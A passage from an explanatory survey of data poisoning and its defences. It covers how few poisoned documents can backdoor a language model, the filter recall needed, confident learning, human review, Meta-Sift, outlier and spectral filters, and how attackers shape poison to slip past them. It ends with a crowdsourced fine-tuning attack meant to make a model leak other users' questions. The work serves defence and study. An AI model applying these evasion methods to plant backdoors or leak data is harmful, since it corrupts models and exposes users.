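They proved that *a* should generally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly as poison is added, but the values they measured were not whole numbers. They suggest this is because much of what a model learns comes from rare, extreme examples. In a simplified model with that property, *a* is below 2, so dilution still helps but less than the smooth theory predicts. Their experiments used larger shares of poison than backdoor researchers do.

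### What a filter would have to achieve

If the number of poisoned documents matters, a filter has to leave very few of them, however large the clean collection is. Suppose an attacker gets 10,000 documents into the raw data. To leave 250, the filter needs a recall of 97.5%, meaning that it catches 97.5% of the poison. But 250 documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor. To get down to 100, which were not, the filter needs a recall of 99%. The requirement rises with the size of the attack:

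| Poisoned documents in the raw data | Recall that leaves 250 | Recall that leaves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% |

An imperfect filter still forces the attacker to plant more documents. At 99% recall, about 25,000 must enter the raw data for 250 to remain. That is a serious obstacle if the attacker has few ways to add data, and Anthropic argues that getting data into the training set at all limits attackers more than the number of examples does. However, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that planted text can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines. The 25,000 figure also assumes that the filter catches this attacker's documents as often as it caught the poison used to test it. Documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a filter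 that misses one may miss nearly all of them.

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, but one of their results suggests that lower recall may sometimes be enough. For the largest model and one kind of trigger, cutting the poison to a tenth, as a filter with 90% recall would, lowered the attack success rate from 20% to 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, though, and the middle-sized model reached 20.8% with the same number of poisoned documents. The recall a developer needs depends on the model and on the behaviour the attacker has chosen, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

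Filtering also produces false alarms. Suppose the raw data contains a billion documents, 10,000 of them poisoned. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents flags about a million of them. At 99% recall, it also flags 9,900 poisoned documents, so its precision, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, is about 1%. Checking every flagged document by hand, at one minute each, would take one person almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

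Discarding every flagged document takes much less work than reviewing them all, and it loses only 0.1% of the clean data. A developer with a billion documents can therefore accept a high rate of false alarms, as long as nobody has to review them. The loss would matter more if the false alarms fell mainly on scarce material, such as text in a small language or on a specialised subject. Fine-tuning sets are small enough to review. In a set of 10,000 examples, the same false-alarm rate flags about ten clean ones.

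### Why some datasets are harder to poison

The same attack can ruin a model trained on one dataset and hardly affect a model trained on another. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* The study, from David Evans's research group at the University of Virginia, covers attacks that aim to raise the overall error of linear classifiers. These models multiply each feature of an example by a weight, add up the results and choose a label based on whether the total exceeds a threshold.

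Three properties of the data matter, all measured on the scale of these totals, or scores:

- *Separation* is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- *Spread* is how much the scores vary within a class.
- *The attacker's room* is the range of scores that a poisoned example can have. It is limited because, for instance, a pixel can't be darker than black, and a filter that rejects extreme examples can narrow it further.

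Data resist poisoning when the distance between classes is large compared with both the spread within each class and the range of values the attacker can give poisoned examples. Suya and colleagues proved this for an idealised case in which each example is a single number and each class follows a bell curve. For other data, they proved that the error after an attack is at most the clean model's average loss (a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers) on clean data, plus *ε* times the largest loss that one poisoned example can cause, where *ε* is the amount of poison relative to the clean data.

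The proof relies on training picking the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The clean model is one of the options, so the chosen model's total can't be higher than the clean model's. The attacker's room limits how much the poison can add to the clean model's total. For example, suppose the loss is the hinge loss, a standard penalty for linear classifiers. With a clean loss of 0.05 and 3% poison, a room of 3 limits the error to 0.05 + 0.03 × 4, or 17%. A room of 30 raises the limit to 98%, which guarantees almost nothing.

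To compare real datasets, the researchers added 3% poison, used no defence and recorded the worst result from several leading attacks. These are the results for a support vector machine, a common linear classifier:

| Dataset | Error before attack | Increase in percentage points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
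| Handwritten digits, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam and ordinary emails) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A classifier's accuracy before the attack is a poor predictor of how much poison will harm it. The classifier for the census records gets more than a fifth of cases wrong, yet poison adds little to its error. The last row is the most relevant to data-centric AI because the researchers made that dataset by removing the 3% of emails closest to the boundary between spam and ordinary mail. This nearly eliminated the original errors, so by the usual test it improved the data, but the attack did just as much damage.

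The two ratios predict vulnerability much better, although the evidence is mostly correlational. In preliminary tests on the digits 1 and 7, gradually changing one property while holding the other fixed also changed the vulnerability gradually. Another test on the Enron data used a filter that rejected extreme examples, which limited the poison an attacker could add. The filter lowered the error after the attack from 34.8% to 28.8%, but the spam detector was still badly damaged.

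### Better features and deep networks

Separation and spread depend partly on how a system represents its data, so a better representation can make the same examples harder to poison. To test this, Suya and colleagues used image networks pretrained on CIFAR-10 to turn pictures of trucks and ships into features, then trained a linear classifier on those features. They compared a small network with a deeper one at several stages of its training. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage. The correlation between each ratio and the damage was −0.98, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Results were similar when the pretraining data contained no trucks or ships.

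This is a security benefit of better data and training, and it suits teams that build small classifiers on top of a pretrained model. But it assumes that the pretrained model is free of poison. If that model learned from web text or images, the developer first has to rule out the kind of attack that Souly and colleagues studied.

There is less evidence for deep networks. In the experiment with trucks and ships, a deep network produced the features, but the attacker could poison only the linear classifier's training data. Suya and colleagues also report preliminary results in which the same properties correlate with the vulnerability of neural networks, provided the networks are similar. Suya (2023) notes in *What Distributions are Robust to Poisoning Attacks?*, a summary for general readers, that attackers still find it difficult to raise the overall error of large neural networks. None of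 these experiments tested backdoors. The researchers expect the same properties to matter for attacks on a single case or a small group, along with where those cases lie relative to the rest of the data.

### Why rare topics are easier targets

An attacker who wants to change the answer to one question has less clean data to overcome if the topic is rare. The Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), as described by Suya and colleagues, proposes that for a given test case, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate an amount of poison proportional to *N*/*n*. Here *n* is the number of clean training examples that the most data-efficient learner would need to get that case right.

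Suppose that 2,000 of the steel plant's 8,000 training photographs show gouges and 20 show hairline cracks, and that the best learner needs five examples of either defect to recognise it. A random sample would need about 20 photographs to include five gouges, and about 2,000 to include five cracks. Leaving constants aside, the training set can tolerate about 400 poisoned examples aimed at gouges but only about four aimed at cracks, which is the number of clean examples of each defect divided by five. Adding 8,000 photographs without any cracks would double the dataset but leave the cracks just as easy to poison.

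The rule is a conjecture, and *n* is usually unknown. Suya and colleagues note that it can overestimate what attackers can do if they can only insert examples, because it also covers attackers who delete or change them. But the rule describes the most data-efficient learner, so ordinary training may tolerate less poison.

The conjecture gives a security reason for Ng's advice to make sure the data cover the important cases. Collecting more photographs of hairline cracks should make the model's answers about cracks harder to change. This doesn't work against a backdoor unless the developer knows the trigger.

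## Correcting labels and checking examples by hand

Label-cleaning software flags labels that contradict a model's predictions. It finds many random mistakes but tends to miss errors that follow a pattern, because the model learns the pattern. In a backdoor attack, the attacker deliberately makes the false labels follow a pattern. Human reviewers, who don't learn from the poisoned data, catch most images with false labels, but they rarely notice poison whose labels are correct. Many other defences need a small, entirely clean base set, and neither this software nor human review reliably provides one.

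### How confident learning finds wrong labels

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, described a label-cleaning method of that name and released a free program for it, cleanlab. The method needs only the given labels and the predictions of a classifier, which can be of any type. It has four steps:

1. *Predict every label from other data.* The developer splits the dataset into parts known as folds, typically four in the original experiments. A model trains on three folds and predicts the labels in the fourth. After four rounds, every example has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. A model might simply repeat the labels of its own training examples from memory.
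2. *Set a threshold for each class.* The threshold for "scratched" is the average probability of "scratched" that the models give to photographs with that label. If the models are overconfident about one class, its threshold rises to match.
3. *Count given labels against likely ones.* If a photograph labelled "sound" gets a probability of "scratched" that reaches the threshold for "scratched", the method counts it as probably scratched. These counts form a table with the given labels as rows and the likely labels as columns. Examples off the diagonal, where the two differ, are the suspected errors.
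4. *Remove or relabel.* The developer discards the suspects or sends them to a reviewer, then trains a new model. Classes that lost many examples can get extra weight to compensate.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. The predictions may be imprecise as long as they fall on the right side of the thresholds. The chance of each wrong label must also depend only on an example's true class. A leopard may be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard must have the same chance of being labeled "jaguar". A backdoor violates this condition because a scratched sheet's chance of having a false label depends on whether it has the chalk mark.

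### What label cleaning has found

Early on, the method found errors in well-known datasets that researchers had treated as correct. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile". *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a larger search of ten popular test sets, in which people checked the labels that confident learning had flagged. On average, at least 3.3% of a test set's labels were wrong, although correcting them didn't change how models ranked.

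That figure is a lower bound because people checked only what the software had flagged. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a full check of RVL-CDIP, a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages taken from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and sorted into 16 categories such as "letter" and "invoice". Seven student volunteers inspected every page over about two years, and the project lead reviewed each label they rejected or doubted. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong.

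The researchers then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using 11 different models. Their review found that 11.8% of these pages had a wrong or doubtful label. Depending on the model, the method found 10.5% to 22.8% of these errors, and 40% to 57% of the pages it flagged had a bad label. The most accurate model found the fewest errors. Some of the errors are debatable, because the dataset came without definitions of its categories and the researchers had to write their own. But the method missed most of the errors mainly because they were consistent. Of the "letters" that the team could relabel, 84% were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled "letter" learns to classify such memos as letters, so its predictions match the wrong labels.

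Other recent results are more encouraging for ordinary mistakes. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many combinations of techniques. In most cases the best results came from averaging a model's predictions on its own training examples, rather than from held-out predictions. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports gains from adjusting a model so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The experiments used a validation set without wrong labels, which a developer may not have. In object detection, where labels include boxes around the objects, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and Kondermann, 2025) found that even the best methods miss up to 66% of errors. Combined with quick checks by crowd workers, the methods recovered hundreds of errors with far less effort than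 relabelling the data.

A model's prediction may also differ from the label because the example is difficult, so deleting every example where the two differ will remove some of the rare, difficult cases that the dataset most needs. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines benchmarks whose builders kept only the images that models got wrong. This selection also gathers label errors, and stricter selection gathers more of them.

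### Two datasets with fifty false labels

An idealised example shows why the same method can find every random error and no backdoor. Suppose the made-up steel plant has 1,000 photographs, half of sound sheets and half of scratched ones. A model trained on three quarters of them gives a probability of 95% to the answer it has learned for each new photograph.

In one version of the dataset, careless labellers have swapped 50 labels at random, 25 in each direction. Each model trains on 750 photographs, about 37 of them mislabelled. Those 37 have nothing in common, so the model doesn't learn a false rule from them. Given a photograph of a scratched sheet labelled "sound", it assigns "scratched" a probability of 95%. The threshold for "scratched" is the average probability of "scratched" over the 500 photographs with that label. The models assign 95% to 475 of these and 5% to the 25 mislabelled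 ones, so the threshold is 90.5%. The scratched sheet's 95% is above the threshold, so the method flags its label as an error, and it flags the other 49 errors too.

In the other version, a dishonest supplier has put a chalk mark on 50 of the scratched sheets and labelled their photographs "sound". Each fold contains about 12 of these photographs, so each model trains on about 37 of them. This time the model learns that a chalk mark means "sound". It gives a held-out photograph with a chalk mark a 95% probability of "sound" and a 5% probability of "scratched", which is far below the threshold, so the method flags none of the 50. A real model would be less consistent, and the method would probably flag a few.

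This reasoning holds only if the model can learn the trigger from the other folds. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that models learn backdoored examples faster than clean ones, which makes this plausible. If the supplier plants so few photographs that three quarters of them don't teach the trigger, the model's predictions will differ from the false labels and the method will find them, but the supplier can avoid that by planting more. Switching to predictions on the model's own training examples, as Pickler and colleagues recommend for ordinary errors, wouldn't help either, because that model would have trained on all 50.

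Something similar has happened by accident in RVL-CDIP, where some pages are placeholders with the words "image not available", and most of these are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all of them predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholders in the test set. These predictions were all wrong, since a placeholder isn't an advertisement, but they matched the labels of 43 placeholders and contradicted those of the other 11.

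If a developer finds the poisoned photographs, correcting their labels should work better than deleting them. A chalk-marked sheet labeled "scratched" trains the model against the backdoor, much like the German questions with English answers that Souly and colleagues used to weaken theirs. This doesn't work for clean-label poison, which has no wrong labels to correct.

### Experiments with mistakes and poison together

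The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends techniques like confident learning for finding poison with false labels, so that people can review the most suspicious examples. An experiment by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, suggests that this will often fail. After they randomly changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, an image dataset, confident learning found 85% of the errors. They then combined 10% random errors with 9% backdoor poison that carried false labels, and the method found only 36% of the bad examples, averaged over six kinds of backdoor.

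The researchers don't report how many of these were poisoned, but the totals give a range. Out of 50,000 images, about 5,000 had random errors and 4,500 were poisoned, so the method found roughly 3,450 of 9,500. It could have found that many by catching 69% of the random errors and none of the poison. Even if every image it caught was poisoned, it missed almost a quarter of the poisoned images. The result is consistent with the reasoning about the steel plant but doesn't prove it.

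Detectors designed for poison had the opposite weakness. One found 98% of the poison in a dataset without other errors. In the mixture, poison made up 47.4% of the bad examples and the detector found 47.3% of all bad examples, so it probably caught nearly all the poison and ignored the random errors. A team worried about both poison and random errors would need both kinds of tool.

Some label-cleaning methods did better, and how they work helps to explain why. SimiFeat compares an image's label with the labels of similar-looking images, without training a model to predict the labels. It found 75% of the bad examples, so it must have caught at least 47% of the poison. Zhu and colleagues' own method uses a language model that can also process images to check whether each image fits its label. It found over 99% of the bad examples, with false alarms on about 3% of the clean ones. The model had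 already learned from other data what a cat or a lorry looks like, so the poisoned labels couldn't distort its judgements. Zhu and colleagues note that the method is unsuitable for clean-label poison.

Standard tests of data-cleaning tools don't cover photographs that have both a trigger and a false label. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) tested 13 scoring methods on eight kinds of difficult example, in more than 14,000 configurations. They criticize earlier studies for mostly using uniformly random label errors, the easiest kind, and they added more realistic ones. But they define a mislabelled example as having an ordinary image, and an outlier as having an unusual image with the right label, so neither category covers a trigger combined with a false label.

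### What human reviewers catch

If a model trained on the data can't be trusted to judge it, people can check it instead. For *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) hired 48 people from three data-labelling companies to look for poison. The researchers made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each set with 10% poison from a different attack. A different group of three people inspected each set. They saw each image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and the label correct.

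The reviewers found 92% of the poison in the attack that changed only labels, and 89% on average in ten attacks that changed both the image and the label. They did much better on both types than the automated methods the researchers tried. But they found less than 14% of the poison in the five attacks that changed only the image. They also flagged about 9% of the clean images by mistake, so they were hardly more likely to flag this poison than a clean image.

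Reviewers can spot a dog labelled "cat" without knowing about triggers. When the label is right, they have to notice the alteration to the image, which attackers try to make subtle. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people may do better with larger pictures, though Zeng and colleagues say this needs further study. A chalk mark on a full-size photograph would be easy to see, but a reviewer would still need some reason to think it mattered.

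Even catching 89% of poisoned images may not be enough. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are poisoned in the more visible way. At the average error rates, reviewers would keep 829 images, about 11 of them poisoned, which cuts the poisoned share from 10% to 1.3%. For attacks that alter only the image, the share falls only to about 9.5%. Review is also slow, as the two years spent on RVL-CDIP show, and is more practical for a fine-tuning set than for millions of images.

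### One poisoned example in a trusted set

A team could instead use human reviewers to prepare a small base set and let an automated defence check the rest. Many defences need such a set, for example to learn what clean images look like. Zeng and colleagues took five of them and measured what happens when the base set contains a few bad examples:

| Defence | Purpose | Bad examples in the base set | Result with a clean base set | Result with the bad examples |
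|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% of poison caught | 3.11% |
| MNTD | Recognise backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | Score of 99.9 (50 is chance) | 62.8 |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% attack success | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% attack success | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% |

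A few chosen errors again did more harm than many random ones. The frequency detector learns to tell clean images from artificially altered ones, and a single poisoned image made it useless, presumably by teaching it to treat the trigger as normal. With less than 1% poison in its base set, I-BAU barely reduced the attack's success rate from the 97.4% it reaches without any defence. Random label errors did much less harm to MW-Net. With a fifth of its base set mislabelled, it was still far more accurate than ordinary training, which reached 70%.

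The human reviewers' work falls short of this standard. A developer who picks 100 images at random from a set that is still 1.3% poisoned has about a three in four chance of getting at least one poisoned image. The researchers also tried five automated ways to select clean images, mostly by looking for outliers, and many of the results were worse than random selection. Against one clean-label backdoor, every image that one of these methods selected for the attacked class was poisoned.

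### Splitting the data to isolate the poison

Zeng and colleagues' remedy, Meta-Sift, divides the data differently. In confident learning, the folds are random, so every training set contains some of the poison and the model learns to predict the false labels on the rest. Meta-Sift searches for a split in which a model trained on one part makes the worst possible predictions on the other. In the example with 50 falsely labelled photographs, the ideal split separates the 950 clean photographs from the poison. The clean part contains no chalk mark paired with "sound", so a model trained on it detects the scratches in the poisoned photographs, and its predictions contradict all 50 labels.

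There are too many possible splits to try them all, so Meta-Sift gives each example *i* a weight *v*ᵢ between 0 and 1. A high weight means that the example belongs in the training part. Meta-Sift trains a model to reduce Σ*v*ᵢ*L*ᵢ, where *L*ᵢ is the model's loss on example *i*, while adjusting the weights to increase Σ(1 − *v*ᵢ)*L*ᵢ, the loss on examples outside the training part. To save computation, a small second network calculates each weight from the example's loss.

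Meta-Sift first trains the model for one pass through the whole dataset, with every weight set to 1. During a second pass, it updates the model and the weights in turn, then stops while most examples still have high weights. It repeats the procedure five times from different random starting points and scores randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images. It then averages the scores and selects the highest-scoring images in each class. On CIFAR-10, this takes about eight minutes.

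The researchers tested up to 12 attacks on four image collections: CIFAR-10, traffic signs, faces of public figures and parts of ImageNet. In every test that they counted, the selected base set of about 1,000 images contained no poison. On CIFAR-10, this held when they poisoned up to 40% of the data or of the attacked class. The defences worked about as well with these base sets as with clean ones. For example, I-BAU reduced one backdoor's success rate on traffic signs from 97.4% to 10.7% with the selected base set, and to 12.6% with a random clean one.

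The results with the least poison are weaker evidence than they look. In some of these tests, 1% of the attacked class was poisoned, and the base set included 100 images from that class. If those 100 had been chosen at random, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that none were poisoned. The tests with a third of the class poisoned are far more convincing, because a random choice of 100 would include about 33 poisoned images.

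Clean-label poison is also a harder case for Meta-Sift. A model trained on clean photographs would correctly label a chalk-marked sound sheet "sound", so its loss might be low and the split might not isolate the poison. Zeng and colleagues argue that every attack changes the data enough for the method to work. It did select clean base sets in their clean-label tests, but it could safely select fewer images than when the attacker changed only labels. On the traffic signs, it could select about 4,000 images under a label-only attack. Against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, its precision stayed high only up to about 2,000, or 5% of the dataset.

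A selection that small is enough to support another defence but too small to train a good model. Meta-Sift therefore provides a base set rather than a cleaned dataset, and the developer still needs a defence that works against the attack in question.

### Attacks designed to fool Meta-Sift

An attacker can defeat Meta-Sift by poisoning at least half of the data or of one class, because the method assumes that most examples are clean. When the researchers raised the poisoned share to 50%, the base sets contained between a quarter and two thirds as much poison as a random selection would. Poisoning half of a large collection is difficult, but a supplier who provides most of the examples of a rare defect might be able to poison half of that class.

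Zeng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method, can see all the training data, and disguises the poisoned images with faint noise. One version of the noise makes the images look normal to a model trained on clean data, and another gives them high scores from a trained copy of Meta-Sift. Both disguises worked on the models they targeted, and the trained copies selected only poisoned images for the attacked class. But when the researchers ran Meta-Sift afresh on the altered dataset, it again selected 1,000 clean images. The result was the same for both disguises with each of three attacks.

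The six tests are not equally informative, because the disguise sometimes ruined the attack. Narcissus succeeded 100% of the time without the noise and less than 10% of the time with it, so an attacker would gain nothing by adding the noise. BadNets, which adds a small visible patch and a false label, still succeeded about 90% of the time, and Meta-Sift kept it out of the base set. The BadNets result is evidence of robustness, but the method's designers ran the test themselves, and the disguises targeted models that had already been trained. A stronger attacker would design the poison to survive the new training run as well. The designers expect this to be hard, because the attacker would have to anticipate how both the model and the weights will change, but they leave open whether anyone can do it.

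## Filtering out unusual examples

Outlier filters score each training example by how unusual it is and remove the highest-scoring ones. They stop attackers who don't plan for them, and for simple models a developer can estimate the most damage that poisoned examples could do after filtering. But an attacker who knows the filter can often make poisoned examples that score within the normal range. Filters that use a trained network's internal activations catch many backdoors that simpler filters miss, but an attacker who knows about them can often evade them too.

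### What the filters measure

Every such filter needs a definition of "unusual". Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five common definitions in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. For each definition, the developer scores how unusual every example is, discards the 5% with the highest scores in each class, and trains on the rest. Below, *x* is an example's list of features, such as pixel values or word counts, and *μ* is the average of *x* over all examples with the same label.

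- *Distance to the class centre.* The score is ‖*x* − *μ*‖, the straight-line distance from the example to the average. The filter assumes that poison lies far from the average overall.
- *Distance along the line between classes.* The score is |(*μ* − *μ*′) · (*x* − *μ*)|, where *μ*′ is the average of the other class. Only movement towards or away from the other class counts, on the assumption that other differences are irrelevant.
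- *Distance to neighbours.* The score is the distance from *x* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, with *k* = 5 in these tests. This assumes that poisoned examples are isolated.
- *Training loss.* The developer trains a model on everything, poison included, and scores each example by its loss. This assumes that the model will fit the poison badly.
- *Distance from the main directions of variation.* The score is ‖*x* − *Px*‖, where *Px* is the closest match to *x* that uses only the few directions in which the data vary most. This assumes that honest examples vary mainly in those directions and poison does not.

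These assumptions suit accidental errors, which usually occur independently of one another. To see how a distance filter handles deliberate errors, suppose the made-up steel plant describes each photograph by two numbers, the length of the longest dark line and the roughness of the surface. Sound sheets average 2 for length and 3 for roughness, and the filter removes any photograph labelled "sound" that is more than 6 units from the point (2, 3).

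A crude attacker submits a photograph of a badly gouged sheet labelled "sound". It measures 32 and 43, so its distance is √(30² + 40²) = 50, and the filter removes it. A more careful attacker submits a photograph of a faintly scratched sheet with the same label, which measures 5 and 7. Its distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so it stays in the training set and helps teach the model that faintly scratched sheets are sound. The filter also wrongly discards a correctly labelled photograph of a sound but rusty sheet, which measures 2 and 10 and is therefore 7 units away.

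### Poison within the normal range

Koh and colleagues first tried existing attacks, whose designers had mostly ignored filters, and none got past the five defences. They then designed attacks to get past the filters. Even with the filters in place, 3% poison raised a linear classifier's test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. They tested the filters one at a time, but they had designed the poison to pass all of them, so combining the filters would probably not have helped much.

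Filters that look for isolated or badly fitted examples can miss small groups of poisoned ones. If several poisoned examples lie close together, each has near neighbours, so none looks isolated. Fitting a group also reduces the total training loss more than fitting a single point, so the loss on each member falls. A large enough group can create one of the main directions of variation in the data. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common linear classifiers, grouping the poison doesn't make it less effective.

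The two filters based on class averages are harder to distort, because 3% poison barely moves an average. But their stability also makes them predictable, so the attacker can stay just inside their limits. When the data have many features, an example can stay within the limit and still be far from the average on one of them. If a clean email differs from the average by 1 on each of 100 word counts, its distance from the average is √100 = 10. An email that matches the average on 99 counts and differs by 10 on the last is equally far away, although its last count is extremely unusual. The Enron data have more than 5,000 word counts, so the same calculation would allow a difference of about 71 on a single count.

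The effect of one of the attacks depended heavily on the dataset. With 3% poison, it raised the error to 21% on Enron, but only from 1% to 8% on the photographs of dogs and fish, and it hardly affected the digits 1 and 7. This fits Suya and colleagues' finding that well-separated classes resist poisoning when the attacker's choice of poison examples is tightly limited. Among the filters, the one based on distance to the class centre was essential, because without it a single extreme example can do unlimited damage. The filter along the line between classes reduced the error by a few percentage points, and the neighbour and main-direction filters gave almost no further protection.

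Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the test set and the details of the training method, which is more than most real attackers have. Their results show that a filter can't guarantee protection against an attacker with this much knowledge, but a typical attacker may do less damage.

### The most damage that can remain

Testing more attacks can't show that a filter is safe, because someone may invent a better one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead calculated a limit for every attack that raises overall error. If the attacker adds a share *ε* of poison relative to the clean data, the model's loss after filtering is at most approximately

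min over *θ* of [ *L*(*θ*) + *ε* × max *ℓ*(*θ*; *x*, *y*) ].

Here *θ* is any model the developer could have trained, *L*(*θ*) is its average loss on the clean data, and the maximum is its loss on the worst example that could pass the filter. Suya and colleagues' limit has the same two terms, and a filter tightens that limit by shrinking the set of permitted examples. Any model gives a valid limit, so the calculation looks for the model that gives the lowest one. It repeatedly finds the worst permitted example and adjusts the model to fit it better. Together, these examples form an attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, the limit is realistic.

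The limit holds under three conditions:

- The dataset must be large enough for the training loss to reflect the loss on new data.
- The filter must not discard so many honest examples that it changes the model.
- The loss must be convex, which means that training can't get stuck in a poor solution. This holds for linear classifiers but not for deep networks.

The limit also concerns overall loss, so it doesn't cover backdoors.

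Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed an ideal filter that knows the true class centres, and found that even this doesn't protect every dataset. With 30% poison, no attack they tried raised the error above 4% on the digits or on the dogs and fish, and the calculated limits were 7% and 10% respectively. On IMDB, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

A real developer has to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. With up to 5% poison, both image datasets were still safe. With 30%, the error rose to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. That much poison moves the centres and turns the line between them, so that examples far outside the original cutoffs now pass. A developer can avoid this by calculating the centres from a trusted base set, if one is available. Calculating the limit also requires clean data, so it can help a developer choose a defence at the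 design stage, but it can't certify a model already trained on suspect data.

### Looking inside a trained network

Raw pixels are a poor place to look for a small trigger, because honest photographs differ from each other in far bigger ways. A trained network's internal representation is more revealing. The trigger predicts the attacker's label, so training amplifies it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, based a filter on this:

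1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, collect the representation *r* of every example and calculate their average, *r̄*.
3. Find *v*, the direction in which the representations vary most.
4. Score each example by ((*r* − *r̄*) · *v*)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples and train a new network on the rest.

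The spectral filter removes the examples that lie furthest out along the main direction, because a large enough group of poisoned examples will have created that direction. This is nearly the reverse of the filter that Koh and colleagues tested, which removes examples that the main directions describe poorly.

On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in one class, or 5% of that class, were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of triggered test images. The filter often removed all the poisoned images, and a new network trained after filtering misclassified triggered images at a rate within 1% of a clean network's. To be safe, the filter removes 1.5 times as many images from every class as the developer thinks could be poisoned in total. With a limit of 250, it removes 3,750 of about 50,000 images, and at least 3,500 of those removed are clean.

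Tran and colleagues also proved that the method works if two conditions hold. Within both the clean and the poisoned examples, the variance must be at most *σ*² in every direction, and the squared distance between the two groups' averages must be at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *ε* is the fraction of the class that is poisoned. With 5% poison, the averages must be about 11*σ* apart, and with 1% about 24*σ*. Rarer poison therefore has to stand out more for the guarantee to apply, which is a disadvantage against backdoors because they can work even when the poison is very rare.

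Natural variation can also hide the poison. SPECTRE, a later method, first estimates the average and spread of the clean data using statistics that a few bad examples can't distort much. It then rescales the representations so that the clean data varies equally in every direction, a step that *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes as whitening. Suppose clean images have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the class is poison displaced by 8 in the narrower direction. Before rescaling, the variance is 100 in the wide direction and only about 4 in the narrow one, so the spectral filter checks the wide direction and misses the poison. Afterwards the variances are about 1 and 4, so the filter checks the direction in which the poison is displaced.

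Activation clustering sorts the representations into groups and looks for one that doesn't belong. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GradSentry* that clustering needs enough examples to form reliable groups and can fail when poisoned examples are very rare or in the majority.

All three methods rely on the poison being separate from clean data inside the network, which is one of the hidden assumptions that Khaddaj and colleagues identified. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test in which this assumption failed. The poisoned images had no visible trigger, and their representations lay close to those of clean images. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned. The researchers gave the spectral filter the class to search and let it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and in its best case it found almost half. Flagging at random would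 have caught about 17. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoors, although the studies it cites for this are several years old.

Training loss is also a poor guide to which examples to remove when training deep networks. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studied attacks that change the prediction for one chosen image. In one experiment with 500 poisoned images and a network trained from scratch, only 8% of the poisoned images made the attack succeed. Those images didn't have the highest loss, so filtering by loss removed many clean images without stopping the attack.

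The effective images differed from other images, and from each other, in their gradients, which describe how training on each image would change the network's weights. A filter that removed images with isolated gradients therefore greatly reduced the success of several leading attacks. The explanation assumes that the attacker can make only faint changes to existing photographs, which limits how closely the effective images can be grouped. An attacker who can submit any image doesn't have that restriction.

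### Anomaly detectors for text

Companies that fine-tune language models on conversations from the public need filters that work on text. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three text anomaly detectors on 5,040 honest mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model reveal other contributors' questions. They contained only ordinary questions and requests for questions, with nothing harmful or garbled.

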